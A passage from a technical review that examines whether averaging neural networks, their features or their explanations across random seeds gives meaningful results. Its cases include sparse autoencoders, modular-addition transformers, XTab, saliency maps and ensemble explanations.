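2. They approximated the stack of all the Ls by mixtures of just 128 new rows, which had to be sparse (mostly zeros) and free of negative numbers.
3. They used these rows as the new second layer, and chose new third-layer weights to bring the products as close as possible to the averages from step 1.

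Because the model is linear, the averaged products from step 1 give exactly the mean of the 100 models' scores. Step 2 makes the rows readable. The rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same span as (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), but the constraint rules out the second pair because it contains a negative number. The constraint is there because people find non-negative, sparse maps easier to read, not because the trained models tended towards them.

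The 128 maps are therefore partly a product of the factorisation. Mensch and colleagues started both the training and the factorisation from known resting-state networks. Without this starting point, most components still made sense, but some were scattered over brain regions with no interpretable connection. The researchers describe these as likely artefacts of random initialisation. The constraints also worked only after training, because imposing them during training greatly reduced accuracy.

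The final model was more accurate than decoders trained separately on each study in 28 of the 35 studies. Its average gain across all 35 was 5.8%. This supports the averaged classifiers, but it can't show that one set of 128 maps is better than another with the same span. Building a consensus from each half of the 100 runs and comparing the two would test the maps more directly.

### The rainbow model

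In *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023) use a rainbow model, in which the neurons in a layer are random draws from a probability distribution over weights. They expect different runs to share this distribution, but they do not expect individual neurons to match between runs, even after reordering.

Consider a hidden layer of d neurons with incoming weights w₁ to w_d and the nonlinear function σ. Apart from a fixed scale, the similarity between inputs x and x′ is

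k(x, x′) = (1/d) Σᵢ σ(wᵢ·x) σ(wᵢ·x′)

This is a mean over random draws, so its mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/d. Two wide layers with entirely different neurons therefore have nearly the same similarity matrix. If two sets of activations have the same dot products for every pair of inputs, one set is a rotation of the other.

The next layer receives these rotated activations, and the model assumes that its weights are rotated to match:

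Wⱼ = Wⱼ′Aⱼ₋₁

Here the rows of Wⱼ′ are fresh draws from layer j's distribution, and Aⱼ₋₁ is the rotation that brings the previous layer's activations as close as possible to a common reference. Guth and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the networks converge to a single function as their width grows.

Rotating ReLU neurons, unlike reordering them, does not preserve the network's function exactly, so it is not strictly a weight symmetry. Networks aligned by rotation agree only statistically, and the layers must be wide. But rotations can align layers that permutations cannot. Guth and colleagues cite earlier work in which the error left after reordering random neurons shrank as layers widened, but more slowly when there were more inputs. They prove that the rate for rotations does not depend on the number of inputs.

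The main quantity averaged is the covariance of a layer's weights, C = WᵀW/d. Reordering the layer's neurons does not affect it. But its rows and columns refer to the previous layer's activations, which differ by a rotation between runs, so each covariance must be rotated to ACAᵀ before averaging, where A is the rotation that aligns the activations. Suppose a layer has two inputs. In one run the covariance is 4 along the first and 0 along the second, and in another run it is the reverse. The plain mean is 2 along both, which suggests that the layer has no preferred direction. If the activations differ by a quarter turn, rotating one covariance before averaging gives 4 and 0 again.

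The covariance also captures what a weight average would miss. In the version of the model that Guth and colleagues tested most, each layer's weights follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. The mean of many independent draws is close to zero, even after rotation, so averaging the weights would erase what the networks had learned.

### Testing the rainbow model

Guth and colleagues ran most of their experiments on scattering networks, which are image classifiers with fixed filters, where training only determines how to combine the filters' outputs. They trained networks with seven hidden layers on CIFAR-10 and varied the width by a factor of 64. After rotation, the activations in every layer came closer to those of a wide reference network as the width grew. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, this held for most layers, but in the last few the error was still about as large as the activations.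 Guth and colleagues fitted the rotations on training images and measured the errors on test images, so the agreement was not just a result of fitting.

To test the covariances, they used smaller scattering networks with three hidden layers, which reached up to 84% accuracy. In a layer of width 128, about 30 directions carried nearly all the useful information, since projecting the weights onto them did not reduce accuracy. Averaging the covariances of more networks preserved these directions, which the runs shared, and flattened the rest of the spectrum, as one would expect if the rest was left over from the random starting weights. The covariances also came closer to those of wide networks as the width grew, but this does not show that the full distributions did.

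The most demanding test builds new networks from the covariances. Guth, Ménard and Rochette describe the procedure in *What has my network learned?*, a set of slides about the model. They draw the first layer's weights at random with the right covariance, run images through the layer, and find the rotation that aligns its activations with the reference. They then rotate the second layer's covariance to match, draw that layer's weights, and continue to the last hidden layer.

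| Widest networks, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained network | 92% |
| New hidden layers, final layer copied and rotated | 85% |
| New hidden layers, final layer retrained | 89% |

The covariances in this test came from a single trained network, since wide networks have similar ones. The 89% accuracy with randomly drawn neurons is best compared with the accuracy of methods that learn nothing in the hidden layers. Guth and colleagues report that most of those methods score below 83%, although one reaches 90%.

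The result depends heavily on width. Narrower networks lost more accuracy when their weights were redrawn, and on ImageNet the Gaussian version was inadequate at widths used in practice. Guth and colleagues note that individual neurons in ImageNet networks sometimes specialise in a particular kind of object, which a single Gaussian cannot describe. Networks that learn their own spatial filters also need other distributions. All the evidence comes from image classifiers, although McCann's random-rotation claim about small transformers would be consistent with the model if true.

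Guth and colleagues also followed the weights of one seven-layer network during training. Training mostly stretched the cloud of neurons along a few directions, while the neurons kept their positions relative to one another. Undoing the stretch after training nearly recovered the random starting weights. So in that network, a neuron's exact weights depend more on the random seed than on the task, while the task affects the shape of the whole cloud.

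### Two kinds of seed in autoencoder studies

Sparse autoencoders are a popular way to find features in a network's activations, but they are also trained networks with their own random seeds. If two analyses find different features, the difference may come from either the networks or the autoencoders.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on one layer of the language model Pythia-160M. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Since the features have no natural order, Paulo and Belrose paired them by solving an assignment problem. Each feature has an encoder vector, which detects it, and a decoder vector, which writes it back into the activations. A feature counted as shared if both vectors led to the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

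Only 42% of the features were shared. An earlier write-up by EleutherAI, the group where both researchers work, gives 53% for the same layer and autoencoder size, so the exact share is uncertain. In Llama 3 8B, with autoencoders of about 131,000 features, the share was 30%. When one autoencoder was compared with eight others, about 35% of its features still had no counterpart in any of them.

The overlap fell when the autoencoders had more features or when more features were active at once, and it rose with longer training. An older type of autoencoder, which penalises the total activity of its features, gave more overlap than the TopK type used in the main experiments, which keeps only a fixed number of features active. Features that appeared in more of the autoencoders were easier to interpret on average, but many of those found in only one also had clear meanings, so a clear meaning does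 not guarantee that a second autoencoder would find the same feature.

The problem resembles that of the brain decoder. An autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations does not depend on the order of its features, so reconstructions from several autoencoders are easy to average. But the average reconstruction does not determine a list of features, just as the product of two layers does not determine the layers. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of features is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than the only correct list of what the model uses.

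McCann's experiments varied the network's seed instead and reused one network's autoencoder on another, which avoids the noise of training a second autoencoder. A study that trains one autoencoder on each of two networks mixes differences between the networks with differences between autoencoder training runs. Even if the networks had identical activations, a comparison like Paulo and Belrose's would find only about 42% of the features in common, so a result of 40% would be hardly any evidence that the networks differ. To separate the two effects, a researcher can train several autoencoders on each network and check whether autoencoders from different networks share fewer features than autoencoders from the same network.

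### Modular addition

The average of a quantity can mislead even when the quantity does not depend on neuron order. The clearest example comes from small transformers that learn to add modulo 113, which means finding the remainder when a + b is divided by 113.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out in detail how such a network does this. It places each number a on several circles by computing cos(wₖa) and sin(wₖa), where wₖ = 2πk/113. It then combines the positions of a and b into cos(wₖ(a + b)) and sin(wₖ(a + b)), and gives each possible answer c a score of roughly

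Σₖ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

Every term is largest when c is the right answer. There are 56 different frequencies k. One would be enough in principle, but a single wave is almost as high at some wrong answers. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 gets 0.998 of the maximum. With k = 35, the same answer gets −0.990 of the maximum, so adding the two waves removes the false peak.

Nanda and colleagues trained five networks with the same settings and different seeds. All five used this algorithm, but with different frequencies.

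| Network | Frequencies used |
|---|---|
| Main run | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

Removing these frequencies from each of the four additional networks raised the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to between 6.5 and 11, which is worse than guessing. Removing all the other frequencies instead lowered it to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The short list of frequencies therefore describes each network faithfully.

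Nanda and colleagues found the frequencies using spectra, such as the total strength of each frequency in the weights that represent the input numbers. This spectrum stays the same if the neurons change places or the residual stream rotates, so neither affects its average across networks. The average over the five networks would still contain 17 frequencies, although no network uses more than five. If every network picked four of the 56 frequencies at random, we would expect about 17 different frequencies across five networks and about 55 across fifty. An analyst who saw only the average of fifty spectra might wrongly conclude that each network uses nearly every frequency weakly, rather than relying on a few.

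More seeds make this worse, because the task has a symmetry. Multiplying every number by the same m, modulo 113, keeps the sums correct, since a + b = c implies ma + mb = mc, but it turns a wave of frequency k into a wave of frequency mk. The network's design does not distinguish between the numbers, and any random choice of starting weights and training examples is as likely as its relabelled version. Since 113 is prime, some relabelling turns any frequency into any other, so the spectrum averaged over enough starting weights and training sets must be flat, whatever the individual networks have learned.

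Averaging similarity matrices goes wrong in the same way. In a single network, the similarity between two numbers rises and falls in waves as the difference between them grows. But if all 56 frequencies have equal strength in the average, the waves cancel, and the similarity between any two different numbers is −1/112 of a number's similarity with itself. The average then looks like the similarity matrix of a network that treats the 113 numbers as unrelated labels.

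A better summary removes the frequency labels before averaging. For example, a researcher can sort each network's frequency strengths from largest to smallest and average the sorted lists. For the five networks above, this would give three to five strong entries followed by a long weak tail. Some of that decline comes from the sorting itself, since sorted random numbers also fall from high to low, so the result should be compared with the same average for untrained networks. The sorted average also cannot show which frequencies a particular network uses, and these can differ completely between networks, as they do between seed 2 and the main run, whose three and five frequencies do not overlap.

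Averages over seeds also need care with timing, because these networks show grokking, in which they memorise their training examples early and start to answer new ones correctly much later. In Nanda and colleagues' runs, all five networks had finished memorising by about step 1,400 but reached the later stages at different times. A mean accuracy curve over many seeds would therefore rise more gradually than any single curve. Some runs may never generalise. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports that individual seeds can flip between generalising and failing to, in networks with about 12,000 weights. Spectra from runs that generalise should not be averaged with spectra from runs that fail to.

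Networks with similar spectra may still use their frequencies differently. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls the method described above the Clock algorithm. It reports that networks with a similar structure tend to learn a different one, the Pizza algorithm, often in several imperfect copies at once. The algorithm they tend to learn switches abruptly as network width or attention strength changes. An average over slightly different architectures could therefore mix the two algorithms.

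But Clock and Pizza networks may be more alike than this suggests. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, a classical result about combining remainders. After a remapping, neurons from a Pizza network look almost identical to a simpler kind of neuron. If so, the networks differ in their frequencies and the details of their computation but share a more abstract method, which an average of their spectra would not reveal.

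## Averages and the stability of feature importance

Feature importance scores are easier to average than weights, because an input word or pixel is the same in every run even if the hidden neurons are in a different order. A researcher can average the scores from many seeds, explain an ensemble of the networks, or average weights during training in the hope of getting similar scores from each run. All three methods can make explanations more stable, but it is much harder to tell whether they also make them more correct.

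### Ten seeds for one text classifier

In *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019), Madhyastha and Jain tested how much the explanations of text classifiers depend on the seed. They trained convolutional networks (CNNs), which detect short sequences of words, and LSTMs, which process a text one word at a time. Both had an attention layer, which divides a fixed total among the words and combines them in those proportions. The tasks included rating film reviews and labelling hospital records for diabetes or anaemia.

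For each task, they trained ten networks with the same settings and different seeds. They scored each word's importance in three ways: by its share of attention, by the gradient of the output with respect to its representation, and by LIME, which alters the text and fits a simple linear model to the changes in output. On average, 40–60% of the most important words differed between seeds. In one example, two CNNs gave a review the same correct label with high confidence, but their attention fell on completely different words.

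Madhyastha and Jain mostly compared the top 20% of words using the Jaccard distance, which is the share of all the words on two lists that appear on only one of them. If the 40–60% is a Jaccard distance, two lists of equal length have 57% to 75% of their words in common. Two random lists would have a distance of about 89%. In that case, the explanations agreed much better than chance, but not well enough to rely on a single seed.

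Their remedy, aggressive stochastic weight averaging, extends stochastic weight averaging to the whole run. It updates a running average of the weights after every batch, starting with the first. At the end of each epoch (one pass through the training data), it replaces the network's weights with the average, and training continues from there. A variant that updates the average only after larger steps than usual gives similar results. The table shows accuracy and its standard deviation over the ten seeds, in percentage points, without and with aggressive averaging.

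| Dataset | CNN accuracy | CNN spread | LSTM spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 89.8% → 90.2% | 0.79 → 0.25 | 1.34 → 0.32 |
| Film reviews (SST) | 82.0% → 82.5% | 1.01 → 0.39 | 1.11 → 0.60 |
| Diabetes records | 87.4% → 85.9% | 2.26 → 0.25 | 1.44 → 0.60 |
| Anaemia records | 90.6% → 91.9% | 0.98 → 0.20 | 0.49 → 0.34 |
| News articles | 95.5% → 96.0% | 0.23 → 0.11 | 0.32 → 0.17 |
| Tweets | 84.6% → 84.4% | 2.65 → 0.54 | 1.79 → 0.45 |

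Madhyastha and Jain report an average fall of 72% in the standard deviation. The figures for the CNNs match this, but those for the LSTMs give a fall of about 55%. A standard deviation estimated from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter, but most of these falls are much larger than that.

The CNN on the diabetes records had the largest fall, 89%, but it also lost 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. Always choosing the more common label would be right for 80.2% of those test records, so the network lost about a fifth of its advantage over that rule. The paper describes the method as barely reducing performance, which is true of most of the results but not this one.

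The explanations became more stable too. Madhyastha and Jain compared the attention shares p and q from two networks using the relative entropy, Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is zero if the shares are identical. In one of their comparisons, weight averaging reduced it by about 60%. Attention was also more stable with averaging when they used 100 seeds on three datasets. Gradient and LIME scores agreed better across seeds on the datasets they tested.

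### Averaging or staying near the start?

The method changes training by averaging the weights and repeatedly resetting the network to the average. The average includes the initial weights, so each reset pulls the network towards its starting point.

Suppose a weight would move a distance d in every epoch. The mean position within an epoch is then d/2 beyond where the epoch began. After m epochs, the average with resets has moved

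(d/2)(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m)

For the 20 epochs in this study, that comes to about 1.8d. Ordinary training would move the weight 20d, and a running average without resets would end at 10d.

Real weights slow down as they approach a minimum, so the effect depends on how steep the loss is. The next table shows the share of the starting distance from the minimum that would remain after 20 epochs without noise.

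| | Final weights, ordinary training | Average without resets | Average with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep direction, mostly settled after a tenth of an epoch | almost 0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Flat direction, distance shrinking by 10% per epoch | 12% | 42% | 83% |

The resets have little effect in the steep direction, but in the flat direction they keep the network close to its starting weights. This could make runs agree more even though their random starting weights differ, because all the runs began with the same word representations, taken from an earlier model. The resets would keep these representations closer to their shared starting values.

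If the weights stay near their initial values, the attention shares would probably also stay close to equal, because small random weights give every word a similar score. Nearly equal shares have a low relative entropy even when the networks disagree about which word matters most. For example, two networks that disagree about which of two words matters more have a relative entropy of 1.76 if their shares are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), but only 0.02 if their shares are (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55).

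The lists of top-ranked words also became more alike, so flatter attention cannot be the whole explanation. The CNNs became more accurate on four of the six datasets, so the networks cannot simply have learned too little. But accuracy fell on the diabetes records, as we would expect if the resets limited what the network learned on that task.

Madhyastha and Jain did not test averaging the weights separately from resetting the network to that average. Keeping a running average without ever resetting the network to it would show the effect of averaging alone. A second control could omit averaging and penalise distance from the starting weights, with the penalty chosen so that the network ends as far from its start as it does with resets. Without these comparisons, the study shows that the combined method improves stability, but not that averaging is the reason.

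### XTab

Uçar and Hajiramezanali (2022), in *Parameter Averaging for Feature Ranking*, averaged network weights across independent runs without matching neurons. Their method, XTab, ranks the columns of a table, such as age and education in census records. It adds a small mask network to an ordinary classifier. For each row, the mask network gives every feature a weight between 0 and 1, and XTab multiplies the feature by the square of that weight before passing it to the classifier. The loss penalises wrong predictions and large mask weights, so useless features should end up with low weights.

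XTab trains this system ten times with different seeds and averages the weights of the ten mask networks, but not the classifiers. It then runs the averaged mask network on the test rows and ranks the features by their mean mask weight. Uçar and Hajiramezanali prefer this to a vote among the ten networks, which can end in ties and requires storing all ten. One more training run adds a new mask network beside the averaged one to recover any lost accuracy, but the ranking still comes from the averaged network.

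They tested XTab on artificial data with ten features. Feature f6 determined the label in 45% of the rows, f1 in 35% and f2 in 20%, so they expected the ranking f6, f1, f2. They ran XTab and four other neural-network methods ten times each. The last column of the table comes from averaging the ranks they report for each feature over those ten runs.

| Method | Runs with the expected top three | Top three after averaging ranks |
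|---|---|---|
| XTab | 10 | f6, f1, f2 |
| Saliency maps | 5 | f6 and f1 tied, then f2 |
| TabNet | 4 | f6, f1, f2 |
| INVASE | 3 | f1, f6, f2 |
| L2X | 0 | f1, f2, f6 |

The comparison favours XTab because each of its rankings combines ten trained mask networks, whereas the other methods had one training run per ranking. Averaging TabNet's ranks is enough to give the expected order. It does not correct INVASE or L2X, which usually put f1 first. (Their designers intended both for selecting features, and Uçar and Hajiramezanali converted the selections into rankings.)

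The expected order also depends on what "important" means. It ranks features by how many labels each one determined, but a classifier could be right for about 90% of the rows using either f6 or f1 alone. An explanation that puts f1 first is therefore not necessarily unfaithful to its network.

The paper also reports 100 averages, each combining ten of the same 20 mask networks. Their rankings varied less than those of the individual networks. However, the averages shared many networks, so they would agree even if a new set of 20 gave a different ranking, which makes the ten complete runs of XTab better evidence.

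### Why a ranking might survive

Uçar and Hajiramezanali stress that the averaged network ranks features well despite its higher loss. The loss they plot is the mean squared difference between the mask weights and the expected values of 0.45, 0.35, 0.20 and seven zeros. The averaged network's loss is higher mainly because it gives useless features more weight.

Such an error need not affect the ranking. If every mask weight is 0.1 too high, the loss is 0.01, but the order is correct. If instead f6 gets 0.40 and f1 gets 0.41, with all the others correct, the loss is only 0.0006, but the first two features are in the wrong order. So the averaged mask can have a higher loss and still rank the features better.

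It is less obvious why averaging unmatched mask networks keeps any useful information. The structure of the mask network suggests an answer, which the paper does not test. The network has one hidden layer, and before the final step squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, feature j gets a score of

bⱼ + Σₖ vⱼₖ hₖ

Here hₖ is the activation of hidden neuron k, vⱼₖ is the weight from that neuron to feature j, and bⱼ is a constant. The hidden neurons may be in a different order in every run, but bⱼ always belongs to feature j, so averaging it preserves what the runs have in common. Averaging also preserves a feature's total incoming weight, Σₖ vⱼₖ, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

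For example, suppose f6 gets weights of 3 and 1 from two hidden neurons in one run and 1 and 3 in another, while f1 gets 2 and 0 in the first run and 0 and 2 in the second. The averages are (2, 2) for f6 and (1, 1) for f1. The two neurons no longer have separate roles, but f6 still has twice the total weight of f1. Averaging also partly cancels the weights into the hidden layer, which weakens the activations, but this should lower both features' scores by a similar proportion.

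If this explanation is right, the averaged network reflects which features matter overall but has lost much of its ability to distinguish between rows. It did fail to rank f2 first in the 20% of rows where f2 determined the label. Uçar and Hajiramezanali attribute this failure to training with an objective that covers all the rows, so the individual mask networks may have had the same weakness.

XTab also worked less well with five hidden layers, where more of the network depends on neuron order. On census data, the deeper averaged network's feature ranking was inconsistent with those of the individual networks. Keeping all weights between −0.2 and 0.2 made the deeper networks more reliable, and on the artificial data they consistently ranked the features in the expected order.

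A simple control would rank the features by the averaged constants bⱼ alone. Another would compute the ten masks first and then average them, which avoids mixing neurons. If either gave the same ranking as XTab, XTab's success would be weak evidence that averaging the hidden weights helps.

### Averaging saliency maps

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, averaged saliency maps rather than network weights. A saliency map gives every pixel in an image an importance score. The simplest kind uses the gradient of a label's logit with respect to each pixel. They trained 30 copies of ResNet-18 on photographs from ten ImageNet classes, with accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%, and computed a map for each network and image.

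To compare the networks, they calculated μ, the mean map for an image, and σ, the standard deviation at each pixel, and divided the overall size of one by that of the other:

signal-to-noise ratio = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖

For simple gradients, the mean ratio was 0.59, so the variation between networks was about 70% larger than the pattern they shared. More elaborate methods also varied between networks. SHAP had the lowest ratios overall, and GradCAM, which scores coarse regions using a layer near the output, had the highest. Wider networks had less noise and deeper ones had more.

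We can use the ratio to estimate how similar two maps will be. If R is the true ratio, the cosine similarity between two separate averages of n maps is about nR²/(1 + nR²). The reported ratios are slightly too high, because a mean of 30 maps still contains some noise. With no common pattern, the reported ratio would still be about 1/√30, or 0.18. The similarities in this table are corrected for this by subtracting 1/30 from the squared ratio.

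| Method, ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes | Reported ratio | Similarity of two single maps | Similarity of two 30-map averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.386 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| Gradient | 0.589 | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| LIME | 0.997 | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| GradCAM, top layer | 2.363 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

Averaging removes a lot of noise. Woerl and colleagues calculate that averaging 30 networks raises every ratio well above 1. This is slightly optimistic for the worst case, SHAP with VGG19 on CIFAR-10, where they reported a ratio of 0.252. The corrected ratio is 0.17, and averaging 30 networks would raise it only to about 0.95.

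Starting all the networks from the same weights, so that only the randomness of training differed, did not make the maps agree. The ratio rose from 0.694 to 0.830. If the maps had the same overall strength in both experiments, the randomness of training alone accounts for almost 90% of the variance. Fixing the initialisation would therefore be a poor substitute for averaging over complete runs.

Woerl and colleagues warn that averaging removes only the variation between runs. A mean map may be clear and still be wrong, because the architecture and training settings can distort it, and gradients can miss a feature that is already so strong that a small change to it makes no difference.

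### Explaining an ensemble

Averaging the logit gradients of several networks gives the same result as taking the gradient of their average logit, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. The mean gradient map of 30 networks is therefore exactly the gradient map of an ensemble that averages their logits. It describes a working predictor, even if it describes none of the 30 networks well.

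Averaging the networks' explanations can give a different result from explaining their averaged output when the explanation involves a nonlinear step. If one network has a slope of 1 with respect to a feature and another has a slope of −1, the mean of their absolute slopes is 1, but the ensemble's slope is 0. Averaging probabilities instead of logits also changes the result. The slope of a probability p with respect to its logit is p(1 − p), so if two networks' logits have the same slope with respect to a feature, a network with p = 0.99 contributes about 25 times less to the ensemble's gradient than one with p = 0.5.

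In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) measured how large an ensemble must be for its explanations to be stable. For each of five financial datasets, they trained 1,000 small networks that differed only in their starting weights. They divided the networks into 50 separate ensembles of up to 20 members each and compared the explanations of every pair of ensembles. By their strictest measure, two explanations agree only if they have the same five top features and each of those features pushes the prediction in the same direction in both.

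When Ley and colleagues used gradients on one set of loan applications, single networks almost never passed this test, while ensembles of 12 networks passed it about 40% of the time. On another credit dataset, agreement rose from 50% for single networks to 95% for ensembles of 20.

Training 20 networks takes a lot of computation, so Ley and colleagues also tried to get more models from each trained network. They made many copies of a network, added small random numbers to each copy's first-layer weights, and averaged the copies' outputs. They also trained curved paths of low loss between pairs of networks and included networks from along each path in the average. Both methods average outputs, so the networks' neurons need not correspond.

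| Dataset, SmoothGrad explanations | Single networks | Ordinary ensemble of four | Four networks, both methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity loans | 6% | 25% | 55% |
| German credit | 1% | 9% | 17% |
| Census income | 29% | 48% | 61% |
| Credit-card default | 0% | 4% | 11% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 57% | 75% | 83% |

SmoothGrad averages gradients over slightly altered versions of the input. The improvements are large, but identical top-five lists are still rare on the two datasets with 70 or more features.

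Ley and colleagues say that sufficiently large ensembles can eliminate disagreement between explanations, but averaging does this even for meaningless scores. When they made random changes to the weights, larger changes sometimes kept increasing the agreement between explanations while accuracy fell. They therefore chose how much noise to add by limiting the loss of accuracy to one percentage point.

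A lender should give applicants the ensemble's explanation only if the ensemble also makes the decisions.

### A formula for the mean of several runs

In August 2026, Kaya, Kodragjini and colleagues applied the same idea to whole functions in *Universal differential equations for quantifying NF-κB—p53 signaling crosstalk*. They studied how the protein NF-κB affects production of the protein p53 in stressed cells. They took existing equations for p53 and multiplied its production rate by U(z), where z is the measured level of NF-κB and U is a neural network. One network had to fit all 106 cells, while the other constants could vary from cell to cell.

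Since U has one input and one output, its values at a given z can be compared directly between runs, whatever its hidden neurons do. Kaya and colleagues trained the model ten times, excluded runs that diverged and kept at least eight. They averaged the functions from the remaining runs and used symbolic regression, an automated search for short formulas, to describe the mean. Levels of NF-κB at which the runs agreed had more influence on the formula.

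Excluding a run because its simulation diverges is reasonable, since that failure is visible without looking at the shape of U. It would hide real uncertainty to exclude a run that fits the data well but gives an unusual U. After diverged runs are excluded, the mean describes only the successful runs, so readers need to know how many failed.

Kaya and colleagues repeated the analysis with two established sets of p53 equations, known as the Konrath and Hunziker models.

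| | Konrath | Hunziker |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | 7 | 4 |
| Mean U, from low to high NF-κB | 1.8 to 4.5 | 0.8 to 1.1 |
| Formula for the mean | 1.698 + z² | 0.717 + 0.274z |
| Relative error on the measured cells | 0.093 | 0.113 |
| Relative error in recovering a known U from simulated data | 0.188 | 0.073 |

Both functions increase, which supports the conclusion that NF-κB raises p53 production, but the size of the increase differs between them. The values of U are not directly comparable, because doubling U and halving the basic production rate leaves the model unchanged. The researchers kept that rate within set limits, which reduces this freedom but does not remove it. The relative increase, a fairer comparison, is about 2.5-fold in one model and 1.4-fold in the other.

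More seeds would not settle the disagreement, because each mean depends on its equations. The tests on simulated data do not settle it either. They used the same equations to generate the data and to fit them, so they show that the method can recover U when the equations are right. Kaya and colleagues favour the Konrath result because that model includes more of the known biology and fits the cells better. Both reasons concern the equations rather than the averaging.

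The z² formula also needs some caution. Kaya and colleagues fitted a Hill function, a standard curve for gene regulation, to the same mean curve and got an exponent of about 2.1. They take its agreement with z² as evidence from two independent procedures, but an error in the mean curve would affect both fits and could leave them still in agreement.

A mean curve can also have a shape that no run produced. If the learned curve rises suddenly at z = 0.8 in half the runs and at z = 1.2 in the other half, the mean rises in two steps. Fitting a formula to each run before averaging would show whether the runs share a shape.

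### More runs, same bias

The error of an averaged explanation has two parts. Suppose a feature's score has a bias b, which is the same in every run, and a random deviation with variance s², independent between runs. The typical error of an average over n runs is then

√(b² + s²/n)

With a bias of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, most of the benefit comes from the first few runs.

| Runs averaged | Standard deviation of the average | Typical error |
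|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

Adding runs keeps making the average more stable, but the error never falls below 0.3. With 100 runs, an interval of two standard deviations around the mean extends only 0.1 in each direction, while the true value is typically 0.3 away. A researcher who measured only stability would become more confident in the wrong number as runs were added. P-NET's wiring bias is a real example of a distortion that all the runs share.

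In one artificial dataset from the XTab experiments, feature f10 determines which of the other features set the label, and Uçar and Hajiramezanali count it as the most important. Integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path to the input, ranked f2 first in nine of ten runs and f10 between sixth and ninth in all ten. Averaging these rankings would not put f10 first.

On the census data, where the correct ranking is unknown, integrated gradients ranked capital gains first in all ten runs, while XTab ranked age first in all ten, so the two methods disagreed even though each was consistent about the top feature. XTab's result also depended on adding noise to the inputs during training. Without the noise, capital gains came first in five runs, marital status in four and age in one.

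Stability has several meanings. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, varied the images rather than the seed. They found that adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to mislead it, made saliency maps more stable when they added noise to an image, but less stable relative to changes in the network's output. On ten ImageNet classes, it also reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 96.3% to 70.8%. An improvement in one kind of stability is therefore weak evidence that the other kinds, or the network itself, have improved.

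Artificial data with a known answer can reveal bias, provided the task resembles the real one. With real data, a researcher can test the averaged ranking on each network separately. If hiding the top features in the averaged ranking changes a network's output much less than hiding the top features in its own ranking, the average describes that network poorly.

### When runs use different features

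In the earlier network with two identical features, the mean importance was wrong for every run, even though each run's own scores were correct. The same can happen with two closely correlated features. If half the runs give them scores of (1, 0) and half give them (0, 1), the mean is (0.5, 0.5), which matches no run.

This mean is stable. Each score averaged over 25 runs has a standard deviation of 0.1, so two independent averages will usually be close. The ranking is much less stable, because whichever feature happens to dominate in at least 13 of the 25 runs comes first.

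The split is visible in the individual scores. If scores between 0 and 1 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, every run must score either 0 or 1. Here, the two features' scores also move in exactly opposite directions from run to run.

Something similar, though less extreme, may have happened with the census data. Age came first in some XTab runs and marital status in others. The averaged network gives age more weight because age came first more often. Uçar and Hajiramezanali suggest that correlations between the features may partly explain why the runs differ. When features are correlated, they recommend using XTab to select a group of features rather than to rank them. Reporting how many runs put each feature first would show the disagreement that the averaged ranking hides.
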